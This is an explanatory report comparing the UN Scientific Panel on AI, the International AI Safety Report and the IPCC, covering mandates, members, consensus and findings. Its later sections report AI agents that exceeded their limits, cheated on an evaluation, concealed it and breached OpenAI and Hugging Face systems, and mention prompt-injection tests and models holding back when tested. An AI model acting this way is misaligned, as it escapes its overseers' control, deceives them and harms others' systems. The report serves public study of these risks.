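Work on the first edition stopped on 5 December 2024, and the report came out less than eight weeks later. In between, OpenAI released early test results for a new model, o3, which scored well above any earlier model on several of the hardest tests of programming and reasoning. One was a test of abstract reasoning that Bengio said he had until recently thought out of reach. He added a note at the front asking readers to bear in mind that AI had become more capable since the risk assessments were written.

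The Key Updates are short reports on a single theme, published between full editions because, according to the foreword to the first, significant changes can happen within months or even weeks, too fast for a yearly publication. The Australian government's *First key update* (2025) dates the first, on capabilities and what they mean for risk, to 15 October 2025. The second followed in November and covered technical safeguards and risk management. It came out soon enough to discuss the stronger protections that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had put on new models only months before, because they could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon.

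The format is faster partly because fewer people are involved. Thirteen writers produced the second update, compared with 33 for the full edition three months later. The Expert Advisory Panel still advised, but the acknowledgements list only three outside people, for comments and support, and no companies or civil society groups. This suggests a lighter review, though perhaps not for both updates, since the Australian government names four Australian organisations as contributors to the first.

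The updates only partly made up for the report's slowness. Both came out in the last months before the second edition, so for most of 2025 the panel's most recent text was the one from January. The Australian page, last revised in June 2026, lists only these two updates.

The UK government's page on the 2025 edition now directs readers to the Safety Report's own website for "updates and future reports", so the series is evidently meant to continue. If the interval between the first two editions holds, a third will appear in early 2027. It will presumably depend on the countries agreeing to extend the arrangement again, since they have so far extended it one step at a time.

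## How was the UN Scientific Panel on AI created, and how does it work?

The countries behind the Safety Report have never settled on a permanent institutional home for it. The UN Panel has had one from the start in the General Assembly, where every UN member has a seat, so a government would find it hard to dismiss the panel as a British or Canadian project. But this also meant that 193 governments could argue over how much control they should have over the panel, and they agreed on little more than an outline of how it would work. The panel's members therefore had to work out most of their procedure while writing their first report.

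### From the Global Digital Compact to resolution 79/325

UN members agreed to create a scientific panel on 22 September 2024, in the Global Digital Compact, an annex to a broader agreement, the Pact for the Future. They left the details to later talks in New York, led by Costa Rica and Spain. Under a first draft, from March 2025, the panel would have assessed AI partly by "undertaking analysis" and by identifying biases in AI models. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025) proposed stating explicitly that the panel would do no new research. The final text confines the panel to "synthesizing and analysing existing research", so it has no mandate to test a model itself. The ICC's influence on this limit is hard to judge, because others may have wanted it too. By the fourth revision, dated 17 July, the UN General Assembly's draft also excluded military AI, in almost the same words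 as the final text.

Negotiators disagreed most about whether governments should have any influence over the panel. Tony Oweke, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, spoke for a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI. His article *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* says these countries wanted more say in nominating experts and a "tenuous link" through which governments could guide the panel's administration and governance. It says richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. This is one side's account, but it is consistent with what France, on the other side, told the General Assembly in June 2026. France said it had tried to secure the panel's complete independence when governments were drawing up its remit.

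Governments argued much less about technology companies, and broadly agreed that the panel needed protection from them. Industry pays for much of AI research, which Oweke thinks tilts the field towards commercial uses and away from effects on society. Governments were also wary of the UN. Several UN bodies work on AI, and Oweke describes them competing for mandates and shrinking donor money, and lobbying governments to take their side. The negotiators wanted the UN to provide logistics and administration, but not to advise on the content of reports. They were also unwilling to give the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, and called instead for support from across the UN system.

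The General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, which created the panel, without a vote on 26 August 2025. Oweke thinks governments reached consensus by accepting a vague text, because they could not agree on a fuller set of principles. In the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity, a plenary of governments decides how experts write reports, settle disagreements and handle conflicts of interest. The UN Panel has no such plenary, so its co-chairs and vice-chairs have to write the rules as well as apply them. The richer countries largely got what they wanted on government influence, but no one outside the panel wrote rules that might have shown a sceptical government how the panel protects its independence.

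### What the governments did agree on

| Subject | Terms of resolution 79/325 |
|---|---|
| Members | 40 experts, serving in a personal capacity for three years; at most two of the same nationality or affiliation; no UN employees |
| Selection | An open call with published criteria; the Secretary-General recommends 40 names, with "due consideration" for governments' nominees, and the General Assembly appoints them |
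| Leadership | Two co-chairs chosen by the members, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and up to three vice-chairs |
| Output | One summary report a year, and thematic briefs as the panel thinks necessary |
| Contact with governments | The annual report goes to the Global Dialogue; the co-chairs may also brief the General Assembly up to twice a year |
| Conflicts of interest | Candidates disclose financial, professional and personal interests when nominated, and members keep doing so |
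| Staff and money | Secretariat support from existing UN resources, plus voluntary contributions that the UN makes public |
| Future | The General Assembly may decide whether to continue the arrangement at its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027 |

The UN General Assembly's clause on conflicts of interest requires panel members to disclose their interests but does not require anyone to publish the disclosures. It also does not specify who decides when an interest is serious enough to keep a member out of a discussion.

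Governments cannot edit the panel's reports, but under the clause on its future they can change the panel's terms or let it lapse. According to Minkara, the members' term runs until 11 February 2029, so the review will probably come well before then.

### The forty members

The open call ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The UN's digital office reviewed the candidates together with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency. Secretary-General António Guterres then recommended 40 people, whom the General Assembly appointed in February 2026 over American objections. One objection was to "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen them, the Philippine newspaper Inquirer reported. The complaint has some merit. The UN published its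 criteria, which included expertise, a mix of disciplines, and balance between regions and between men and women, but the FAQ does not explain how the reviewers narrowed more than 2,600 applicants to 40.

The panel's 19 women and 21 men come from 37 countries. By UN regional group, 15 are from Western Europe and allied countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia. Ten are from Asia and the Pacific, eight from Africa, four from Latin America and the Caribbean, and three from Eastern Europe. Most are computer scientists, but the panel also includes the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, the space-radiation physicist Melahat Bilge Demirköz, and Sonia Livingstone, a specialist in children's rights online.

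Only the United States, China and Germany have two members each. The Americans, Vipin Kumar of the University of Minnesota and Martha Palmer of the University of Colorado Boulder, are both academics. Of the Chinese members, Jian Wang founded Alibaba's cloud computing business and now directs Zhejiang Lab, while Haitao Song has worked in AI policy and industry. The Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, is a managing director at Sberbank, a state-controlled bank that develops AI models, and chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics. According to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*, Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest over an expert nominated by Russia when the panel was appointed. This was presumably Neznamov.

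The limit of two applies to nationality, which is a poor guide to where people work. The biographies in the United Nations' *Panel Members* show that eight of the forty hold posts at American universities, including the members from Iran, Latvia, Senegal, and Saint Kitts and Nevis. No member from outside China lists a post at a Chinese institution. Holding these posts does not make the eight representatives of the US government, and several American universities are very good at attracting computer scientists. But a Chinese official who counted members by employer instead of nationality would find the panel less balanced than the UN's description suggests.

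Four members work mainly for large US technology companies. Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Ethiopia runs a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya, Joëlle Barral of France leads research at Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel of Germany is a research director at Meta, and Silvio Savarese of Italy is chief scientist at Salesforce. The resolution allows up to two members per employer but doesn't limit the number from one industry, so it permits all four appointments. Oweke doubts that the panel can avoid industry influence with these members, and adds that some of the companies face accusations of suppressing unfavourable research by their own employees.

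### How the first report came together

The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and elected Bengio and Ressa as co-chairs. Its preliminary report was due by the start of July. Bengio described the working method to the General Assembly on 19 June, in a session for which there is an automatic transcript, UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). The panel split into seven working groups:

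- the science of AI and where it is heading
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
- management and governance

Members ranked the groups and joined those that best suited their expertise. Each group had a volunteer facilitator, who kept it to schedule but had no extra say over the text. Any member could read another group's drafts and attend its meetings. In April the whole panel met for three days in Madrid and settled much of the report's structure. It also formed an editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, to make urgent decisions. Most members then had two or three meetings a week, and the panel held more than 60 online meetings in all. According to UN Transcripts, Ressa told reporters on 1 July that members had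 written the report in about a month and a half, using figures that ran through May.

The 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI have other jobs and needed help to write a long report in six weeks. Much of that help came from the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which the negotiators had not wanted in charge. The office, headed by Amandeep Singh Gill, coordinates the panel's secretariat. According to the staff list in the panel's preliminary report, it also supplies everyone working on coordination, fundraising and communications. Nine rapporteurs came from other parts of the UN, including the ITU, UNESCO and the human rights office. According to the FAQ, the secretariat does not direct the science, and the UN does not review or approve the findings.

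Three people from the United Nations University helped draft and edit the text. They answered to the panel on matters of substance, but had to share their work with the secretariat and follow its timetable. Mila, which Bengio founded, says that several members of its community also contributed to the report. Such help is normal. At the June session, Britain asked how panel members and others had divided the drafting and whether the panel would publish its methods, but the co-chairs did not answer either question directly.

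They did answer a British question about overlap with the Safety Report. Ressa called the report an important source and said the panel had relied on its account of AI's risks. Since Bengio also leads both bodies, a government should not treat agreement between their reports as independent confirmation.

The resolution gives the panel no budget of its own, and the panel depends on donations. Bengio told the General Assembly that further in-person meetings would be vital and asked states to help pay for them. The panel lists as donors the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic fund built on the fortune of eBay's founder. The United States, China and Russia, whose rivalry matters most, are not on the list, so the panel avoids the obvious problem of being funded by one of them. But Germany, Japan and Spain are all American allies, and a larger group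 of donors would be easier to defend to China or Russia.

### What "broad consensus" means

According to the disclaimer in the UN Panel's preliminary report, the text represents "a broad consensus among its members", and no member has to endorse every point. The disclaimer also calls their agreement "broad, but not unilateral", where the drafters presumably meant "unanimous". Governments do not have the final say over the text, as they do over the IPCC's summaries, and neither does a chair, as in the Safety Report.

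Bengio told the General Assembly that, at the Madrid meeting, members worried that one person who strongly objected to a statement could hold up the whole report. They decided that each member would read the finished text and either approve or reject it. A member who rejected it could have the disagreement stated at the end of the report but could not stop publication. Nobody rejected it. During the drafting, members looked for wording that everyone could accept, and sometimes kept to points on which "a sufficient majority" agreed, though Bengio did not say how large that majority was.

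A government can therefore infer that all 40 members, including the Americans, the Chinese and the Russian, were willing to let the report appear as the panel's work, but not that any one of them supports a particular sentence. If an American negotiator quoted the report's warning about AI agents that violate instructions, a Chinese counterpart could fairly reply that Wang and Song may never have endorsed it. It is harder for a government to disown an IPCC summary that it has approved.

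Ressa has described the report in stronger terms than the disclaimer allows. At the press conference she called it "the minimum we all agree on" and a lower bound on the panel's concern. She reasoned that 40 people from different backgrounds tend towards moderate positions, and that the most contested findings need the most evidence to be included. This is plausible for the alarming claims, but the same bargaining would also weaken hopeful claims about medicine or economic growth, so the report may be cautious about the benefits as well as the dangers.

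Ressa also told the General Assembly that any member could register an objection to specific wording and that the dissent "stays visible". Other members may be able to see it, but the panel's deliberations are confidential and the published report does not record who objected to what.

### Safeguards that outsiders cannot check

The panel has some protection against outside pressure. Its members are UN "experts on mission", and under that status each has promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. UN regulations also govern their conduct. In June, Ressa listed further safeguards, including ongoing disclosure of interests, confidentiality arrangements, limited roles for support staff, and strict limits on who can attend meetings or see documents.

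These measures may work well, but readers have to take them on trust. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) found that neither the panel's preliminary report nor the documents on its organisation explained how the panel secures its independence. The panel's report set no threshold for consensus. It named the donors but did not give amounts or conditions, or separate money from in-kind support, and it included no declarations of individual members' interests. Tucker and colleagues stress that this is not evidence of capture. They are not opponents of the project, since Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel.

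Tucker and colleagues describe how other scientific bodies handle conflicts of interest. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable public database, while the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps its authors' forms confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. Tucker and colleagues would prefer the UN Panel to publish full declarations and set up a standing committee, with rules for when members must step aside. They also want a firewall between the panel's scientific work and its secretariat, because the UN's digital office has its own policy aims.

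On 25 September, Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported close ties between the panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and said that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. A link through a donor is less direct than a salary from Google or Meta. But the UN's list of members names their employers, whereas only a published declaration would show links through donors. If the panel keeps its members' declarations private, its co-chairs can still manage a conflict, but a rival government cannot check that they have done so.

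### The audience in Geneva

The Global Dialogue, the panel's main audience, lasts up to two days a year and alternates between Geneva and New York. Estonia and El Salvador co-chaired the first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Besides the panel's presentation, the programme had to include a part for senior government representatives and thematic discussions.

Governments had little time to prepare for the Dialogue. South Korea had asked in June to see the report beforehand, and governments received it on 1 July, the day it became public. The IPCC gives its members far longer. The short notice did, however, make it difficult to claim that a government had tampered with the findings. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published the executive summary online in all six official UN languages, but the full text only in English and French.

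The argument over the panel's role had already resurfaced at the June session. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, the UN's main bloc of developing countries, asked whether the report would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations". India, also a member of the group, warned the panel against prescribing policy. Bengio replied that the panel made no recommendations because it would quickly become politicised if it did. Ressa later told reporters that leaving policy out made the report "usable in Washington and Beijing and Manila".

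Governments can still suggest subjects. The EU asked for briefs on topics including education, jobs and cybersecurity, and Ressa listed several topics the panel had discussed, such as child safety, the environment and the use of AI in courts. The September brief covered AI agents, which were not on Ressa's list, so the panel evidently felt free to change its plans after the Hugging Face breach. Briefs let the panel respond within months, though Oweke notes that they get less scientific scrutiny than the annual report.

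The second Dialogue, in New York in 2027, is more ambitious. Its co-chairs are to consult governments and seek "common understandings" on the priorities for governing AI, which will feed into the review of the Global Digital Compact. But the resolution does not oblige governments to accept the panel's findings or even respond to them, so a delegation can ignore any finding it dislikes.

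## What has the UN Panel reported, and what do its critics say?

By the end of November 2026, the UN Panel had given governments three documents. The preliminary report, published in July, covers most of the non-military effects AI might have on a society. A September brief examines one security breach, and a November brief covers how countries can build up their own capacity to use AI. The September brief is the boldest of the three, and critics have examined it most closely.

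### What the preliminary report found

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI organised the report by the subjects of its seven working groups, which it calls domains.

| Domain | Main finding |
|---|---|
| AI science and where it is heading | AI is moving from answering questions to acting on its own, and tests and rules lag behind |
| Science, health, education and agriculture | Systems built for a single task bring measurable gains where people and institutions are ready to use them |
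| Economy | Gains depend on investment in skills, data and reorganisation, and nobody knows who will receive them |
| Security, systems and environment | AI helps attackers and is itself a target, and its environmental costs are growing |
| Human rights, information and democracy | Machine-made persuasion and fakes weaken the shared sense of what is true |
| Culture, autonomy and child safety | AI works badly in most languages, and people turn to chatbots for mental health well ahead of the safety evidence |
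| Management and governance | More than 40 types of governance instrument exist, but they rarely measure whether they work |

The panel's central warning is that safeguards are not keeping pace with what AI can do. It cites many measurements of the growth in ability. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions written to be hard for general-purpose models, the best score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, the best score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026.

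The panel cites a study of the length of software tasks that AI agents can finish, measured by the time a human expert would need. That length has doubled every four to seven months. At the slower rate it slightly more than triples in a year, and at the faster rate it grows eightfold. A chart in the report suggests that the length doubled every 6.6 months before October 2024 and every 4.6 months since, so the faster end of the range is closer to the recent pace.

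The panel's evidence on safeguards mostly concerns their limits. It finds no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and reports a growing number of cases in which they have not. In one set of tests, attackers hid instructions in material that AI coding agents read, and up to 84% of attempts got the agents to run malicious commands. Companies design most of the safety tests for their own models. Some models have memorised the answers to public tests, which inflates their scores. Some can also recognise when they are being tested and may hold back, which would lower their scores. The panel's figures on AI's abilities come partly from tests with these weaknesses, and no one knows how far the errors cancel out.

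The United States holds 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI supercomputers, and China holds 15%. The gap is narrower in models, with American institutions producing 59 notable ones in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. Neither comparison settles how close the two countries are, because the model count doesn't measure quality and the supercomputer list leaves out any that their owners have kept secret.

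The panel found the clearest benefits in narrow systems whose results went to people who knew how to act on them. In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, and an existing network of clinics followed up with those who needed treatment. In an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye, students who used an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in mathematics practice but underperformed in a later assessment. A version that gave hints and worked step by step raised practice scores by 127% and reduced the harm to later performance.

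The executive summary misstates some of the chapters' findings. It says that automated chemistry laboratories have sped up the discovery of materials more than tenfold, but the body of the report says only that they have produced more than ten times as much data. The summary also says that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new since 1945, whereas the chapter on the economy gives roughly 60%, for the United States only, and since 1940. These errors are small, but an official who reads the report in Chinese or Russian cannot check the summary against the chapters, because only the summary is available in those languages.

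The UN's publicity went further. In the press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), Amandeep Singh Gill, the head of the UN's digital office, described the realities in the report as "independently verified". The panel, however, reviewed published research and did not repeat any tests.

### Where the science runs out

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists seven areas, as examples, in which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions:

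- whether productivity gains on single tasks will add up to growth across an economy
- what AI will do to jobs, especially for people early in their careers
- how far AI helps non-state groups to misuse chemistry and biology, and when this could lead to a deliberately caused pandemic
- how much energy, water and minerals AI uses over its whole life, since there is no standard way to measure it
- the full effects of AI's supply chain, from mines to discarded hardware
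- whether laws, codes and other governance instruments work
- how the effects of AI on individuals add up to effects on culture, public life and trust

Cautious economists expect AI to add less than 1% to productivity over ten years, while in one scenario of full automation output rises about tenfold and wages fall sharply. On jobs, the panel cites a relative fall in employment of about 15% among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, and almost no effect in Denmark. It takes this contrast as evidence that institutions shape the outcome. They may well, but the American figure covers only young workers and the panel gives no matching figure for young Danes, so part of the difference may come from the ages of the workers studied.

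The third gap covers only non-state groups because members interpreted the ban on military subjects as also excluding chemical and biological misuse that involves the military. The Panel's report therefore gives governments no information about what a rival's army could do with such tools.

The list omits loss of control over AI, although the panel discusses it at length elsewhere and finds that no reliable methods exist for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. This is a fairly firm statement about present engineering, but it leaves open how likely a disaster is. Because the panel did not use the IPCC's scales of confidence and likelihood, readers have to judge the strength of such findings from words like "may" and from the references.

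The UN Panel's report is much broader than the Safety Report. It covers bias, privacy and the environment, which the Safety Report left out, and discusses languages at length. Machine translation has rendered "intravenous antibiotics" as "intravenous insecticides" in Tigrinya, which has between 7 and 9 million speakers in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. An assessment limited to frontier risks would leave out this kind of error, but a health ministry in the region needs to know about it.

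The panel gave up depth to achieve this breadth. Cyberattacks, loss of control and the environment share a three-page chapter. The panel cites the Safety Report for several of its main points about risk, including the evidence dilemma and the public's dependence on the goodwill of developers. A government that wants the detailed case on frontier risks will still have to read the Safety Report.

### A definition without makers

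Two weeks after the preliminary report came out, Salvaggio (2026) objected to its definition of AI in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*. The OECD's 2019 definition described systems with "human-defined objectives" that people had designed to work with some autonomy. Its 2023 revision dropped both ideas. The EU's AI Act restored the reference to design in 2024, but not the one to human-defined objectives. The panel's definition includes neither. In it, AI systems "perceive, learn and act", and learn from "experience represented by data". Salvaggio argues that this hides the people who build the systems, and that policies based on the report will overlook them too.

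The criticism of the wording is fair. The panel mentions people only later in its explanation, as the source of the texts and images that models learn from. But the OECD had dropped the reference to human objectives almost three years before the panel published anything, so the panel was continuing an existing trend.

Salvaggio's larger claim, that the rest of the report largely loses sight of the makers, is harder to defend. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes that private firms produced 91% of notable models in 2025, and that many decisions about training data, safeguards and release therefore "sit inside private firms". It calls AI persuasion "engineered, not inevitable". It also traces the main causes of harm to design and deployment decisions, in a passage that Salvaggio quotes with approval. A legislator who wanted to hold developers responsible could find support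 in several chapters.

Some of the panel's sentences support Salvaggio's criticism. In one, the panel writes that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", meaning exaggerated flattery, to prolong conversations. Chatbots flatter because companies trained them on human preferences and people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, not because the chatbots decided to. The panel mentions people's preference for agreement but leaves the companies out of the sentence.

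Salvaggio also observes that the case studies tend to illustrate harms with language models and benefits with other kinds of AI. This is roughly right, but the Turkish tutor was a language model, and so, presumably, were the models that helped Mozilla raise its monthly security fixes in Firefox from between 20 and 30 in 2025 to 423 in April 2026.

Finally, Salvaggio thinks Bengio's concern with catastrophic risk shaped the definition, and argues that such warnings work as free advertising for the industry. The report does not show which of the panel's 40 members wrote the definition. A warning can also help a company sell its product and still be correct, so the claim about who benefits does not help a government decide whether to believe the finding.

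### The brief on the Hugging Face breach

The September brief covers events at OpenAI and Hugging Face between May and July 2026. AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks went beyond the limits set for them, cheated on an evaluation and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of both companies' systems. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, no human directed the individual steps. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, adds that the agents stole no customer data and that both companies have since strengthened their safeguards.

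The panel relied partly on a short investigation by METR. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary reposted by Pacifici (2026), describes three people working at OpenAI for a total of six days. Two were from METR, and the third was on contract from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. OpenAI could redact their account, but the investigators stated that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions.

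The panel used the breach to study one way humans might lose control of AI, in which capable agents pursue goals that conflict with what people intended. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), gives the brief's definition, which is that humans have lost control when they cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Researchers had long named three conditions that could lead to this: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allow it. The natural reading of Bengio's remark is that in the summer of 2026 all three came together in a real system outside the laboratory for the first time.

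The panel traces the misaligned goals to training. Developers reward an agent for scoring well, and the agent may learn to score well without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. It may also learn to interfere with the scoring itself, which is called reward tampering. The problem can be worse with more capable agents because they are better at finding loopholes and concealing what they have done.

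People did stop the agents at OpenAI, so the breach was not a lasting loss of control as the panel defines it. The panel concluded that stopping them does not guarantee that humans will keep control of more capable agents. It declined to estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when one might happen, but it did not treat that uncertainty as a sign that AI will remain controllable. The brief says that some experts think human extinction is plausible, that others dismiss it as highly unlikely, and that no reliable estimate exists.

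This restraint is appropriate, because one breach can show that a chain of events is possible but not how often to expect it. The press release is less restrained. It first leaves open whether today's safeguards will work against agents that can plan around them, but then says that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". Gizmodo based its headline on that phrase, *Traditional Safety Measures are ‘Unraveling’ as AI Advances, UN Panel Warns* (Wright, 2026). A minister who saw only the headline would think the panel had settled a question that it had left open.

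For rival states, the most useful finding of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI may be that no single country or organisation sees enough incidents to recognise every emerging pattern. Because AI failures can also cross borders, even competing governments have a reason to exchange incident reports. There is still a reason to keep the reports secret, since a good one also reveals what a company's agents can do.

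The panel describes practices from other dangerous industries, including incident reports, independent scrutiny and several layers of safeguards. One member, Qinghua Lu, cautioned that these may not be enough as agents become harder to monitor.

### Misalignment or misconduct?

The most detailed criticism of the brief came two weeks later from Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They question why the panel chose this case and why it treated the breach as a problem of AI agents. They see it as a familiar failure of secure design and oversight that happened to involve an agent. They argue that the system technically did what its makers had built it to do, because OpenAI gave its agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforced its norms weakly, which led to harmful shortcuts.

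The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had already considered this reading. Its press release calls neglect of basic cybersecurity "the default interpretation and immediate lesson". The members considered this true but insufficient, because they thought current training could also lead agents to adopt goals of their own.

The two sides disagree less about the mechanism of misalignment than their titles suggest. The panel calls an agent misaligned when its behaviour conflicts with what people intended. Tucker and colleagues describe the same conflict and attribute it to the incentives the company set up. Both accounts can be true, because an agent can become misaligned by doing what its training rewarded. The two sides still disagree about whether better security and more responsible companies would be enough.

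At a meeting at the UN in the same week as the Security Council's session on AI, Bengio said that cybersecurity and human monitoring are necessary but cannot be the only safeguards, according to a *Manila Times* report reposted as *Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum* (2026). An agent might persuade a person to help it instead of defeating a technical barrier. If abilities keep growing and nobody solves alignment, Bengio said, it is "almost certain" that some AI will get through our defences. The brief contains no predictions, so a government should keep Bengio's prediction separate from it, which is not easy when he speaks for the panel and for himself in the same week.

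Tucker and colleagues also object to language that makes the agents sound human. The brief already says that words such as "goal", "cheat" and "try" are shorthand for observable behaviour and do not imply a human-like mind, and that the behaviour follows from "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment". This disclaimer is sensible, and it also acknowledges the companies' responsibility, which the critics say the panel neglects.

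The panel did not always keep to its disclaimer. Tucker and colleagues quote a passage in which agents "willingly took the risk of getting no reward at all" for the benefit of their group. The disclaimer does not cover "willingly", which describes a motive. Another of their examples is weaker, because comparing an agent's written reasoning to what psychologists call motivated reasoning need not imply that the agent has a mind.

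The critics also go too far when they treat such reasoning as merely plausible text. Even if an agent's notes are not a sincere account of its reasoning, they may help investigators predict what it will do next, and researchers can test whether they help. The panel had called these traces promising in its preliminary report, provided that researchers make sure the traces reflect how the model actually reached its answer.

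The charge about corporate liability is more serious. Tucker and colleagues argue that a product's intrusion on someone else's systems is enough reason for legal action against the company, without a contested theory of catastrophe. They accuse the panel of looking for a technical fix instead. But by their own account, the brief discusses civil liability as an established way to make those responsible bear some of the costs, and considers how insurers might encourage care. It then lists difficulties, including how to prove causation, what counts as reasonable care, and losses too large for one company to pay.

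Those difficulties are real, but none is a strong reason against liability in a case like this one, where everyone knows whose agents were involved and the losses seem to have been modest. The panel could have said so without prescribing anything. Its caution about liability makes more sense for the larger disasters it worries about, since a bankrupt company cannot compensate a country.

Bengio had already criticised the companies on 23 September, two weeks before the article appeared. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he said that they admit their products pose catastrophic risks, yet offer no convincing technical solutions and say they are locked in a race. This answers the suggestion that the co-chair blames only the machines, but not the question of liability. It was also one member's speech, which the other 39 had no part in approving.

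Their last complaint is that the panel's work is opaque, a criticism Tucker and Dignum had also made of the preliminary report. The press release for the brief repeats the UN's assurances of independence but does not explain who proposed the subject, who drafted the text or how the members agreed on it. The panel has at least released the brief as an advance unedited version and promised to keep earlier versions available, so outsiders will be able to see what it changes.

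### The brief on AI capacity

The second brief, which came out on 22 November, the day before the Barbados summit, is about countries without a frontier model. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reported its main finding, that these countries can still benefit from AI by using existing systems, adapting models that anyone can download, or building their own. The panel sees data as the most reusable part of this work and the part that countries invest in least.

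Access to a model is not enough, and it may not be safe. The *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary from the UN Innovation Network (UNIN), says users can bypass a model's safety protections more easily in some languages with little digital text. A country that relies on tests in English may therefore miss the problem. The panel points to tests developed with native speakers.

*UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems* (Boechat, 2026) gives some of the brief's figures. In the second quarter of 2026, 28.8% of working-age people in the global North used generative AI, compared with 16.2% in the global South. Oversight is incomplete even in rich countries. Among OECD members, 83% have a body responsible for AI in the public sector, but only 39% require a risk assessment before deployment. Boechat also writes that the panel "recommends" adapting existing technology,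 whereas the UN's summary describes several routes that countries may choose from. Journalists and governments can report the panel's findings as advice even if the panel avoids giving any.

According to Xinhua, the panel also thinks that countries can avoid many of AI's risks this way while they prepare to share in the benefits. That is plausible for risks from a country's own use of AI, such as a clinic's dependence on a chatbot that works poorly in the local language. It is less convincing for the risks in the September brief, since Hugging Face had not built the agents that broke into its systems.

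## Should governments approve the findings?

The UN Panel could publish its brief on the Hugging Face breach within about two months of the events because governments did not have to agree to the wording, but this also means they don't have to stand by it. The IPCC, the Safety Report and the UN Panel each balance speed against government commitment differently.

| | IPCC | Safety Report | UN Panel |
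|---|---|---|---|
| How governments affect who takes part | They nominate authors and elect the Bureau that chooses among them | Each nominates one adviser, and the chair appoints the writers | They may nominate candidates, and the General Assembly appoints the members |
| What governments see before publication | Drafts of the report and the summary | Their advisers see drafts | Nothing |
| Who settles the wording | Governments approve each line of the summary, with the authors in the room | The chair | The members, by "broad consensus" |
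| What a government can do if it objects | Block a sentence | Its adviser can ask for a note of dissent | Complain afterwards |
| Usual interval between main reports | Six to seven years | About a year | A year, with briefs in between |

According to Oweke, a panel can lose its scientific credibility if governments are too involved, but its findings can become irrelevant to policymakers if it is completely isolated from them. Government approval is slow and tends to produce wording that every delegation can tolerate. In return, the IPCC gets an agreed account of the science, which governments usually do not question in later negotiations (Geden, 2025). An independent panel can be quicker and blunter, but a minister who dislikes its report can ignore it.

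### What governments cut in 2014

The best-documented case is the summary of the IPCC's 2014 report on mitigation. Delegates from 107 countries met in Berlin to approve it, 20 months before governments adopted the Paris Agreement. The draft had charts that sorted countries into four income groups and showed emissions levelling off in rich countries and growing fast in middle-income ones.

*Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014), by Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a service that reports on UN environmental talks, describes three days of argument in a contact group. The climate report's authors said that income explained emissions better than any other indicator they had assessed. Several developing countries objected that negotiators would use the report's charts in the talks on a new climate agreement. The authors offered to keep the word "income" only in a footnote on method, but several governments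 refused that too. On the Friday evening the group gave up and deleted three figures and part of a fourth, and later the related text. China, India, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Egypt then opposed even references to the chapters that held the deleted material, and the plenary removed those as well. John Broome, a philosopher and one of the report's authors, wrote that Saudi Arabia got everything it wanted on the references, according to Climate Home News' *Saudis accused of deleting part of UN climate science report*.

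There were good statistical reasons for grouping countries by income, but the categories also favoured one side in a negotiation, so this was not simply a case of politics overriding science. *The Politics of Approval* (Hughes 2024) points out that richer countries wanted income to replace the older division between developed and developing countries, under which only developed countries had binding targets. Some developing countries with growing emissions wanted to keep the older division.

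The section on international cooperation was cut more than most. Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016) found in *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* that it shrank from 677 words to 233. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who helped lead the work on the report, complained that governments had treated any text that conflicted with their negotiating positions as unacceptable. He later insisted that his complaint concerned only this section, according to Resources' *Understanding the IPCC*. Everything the governments removed stayed in the full report, as Pidcock (2014) stresses in *IPCC authors discuss how science meets politics*.

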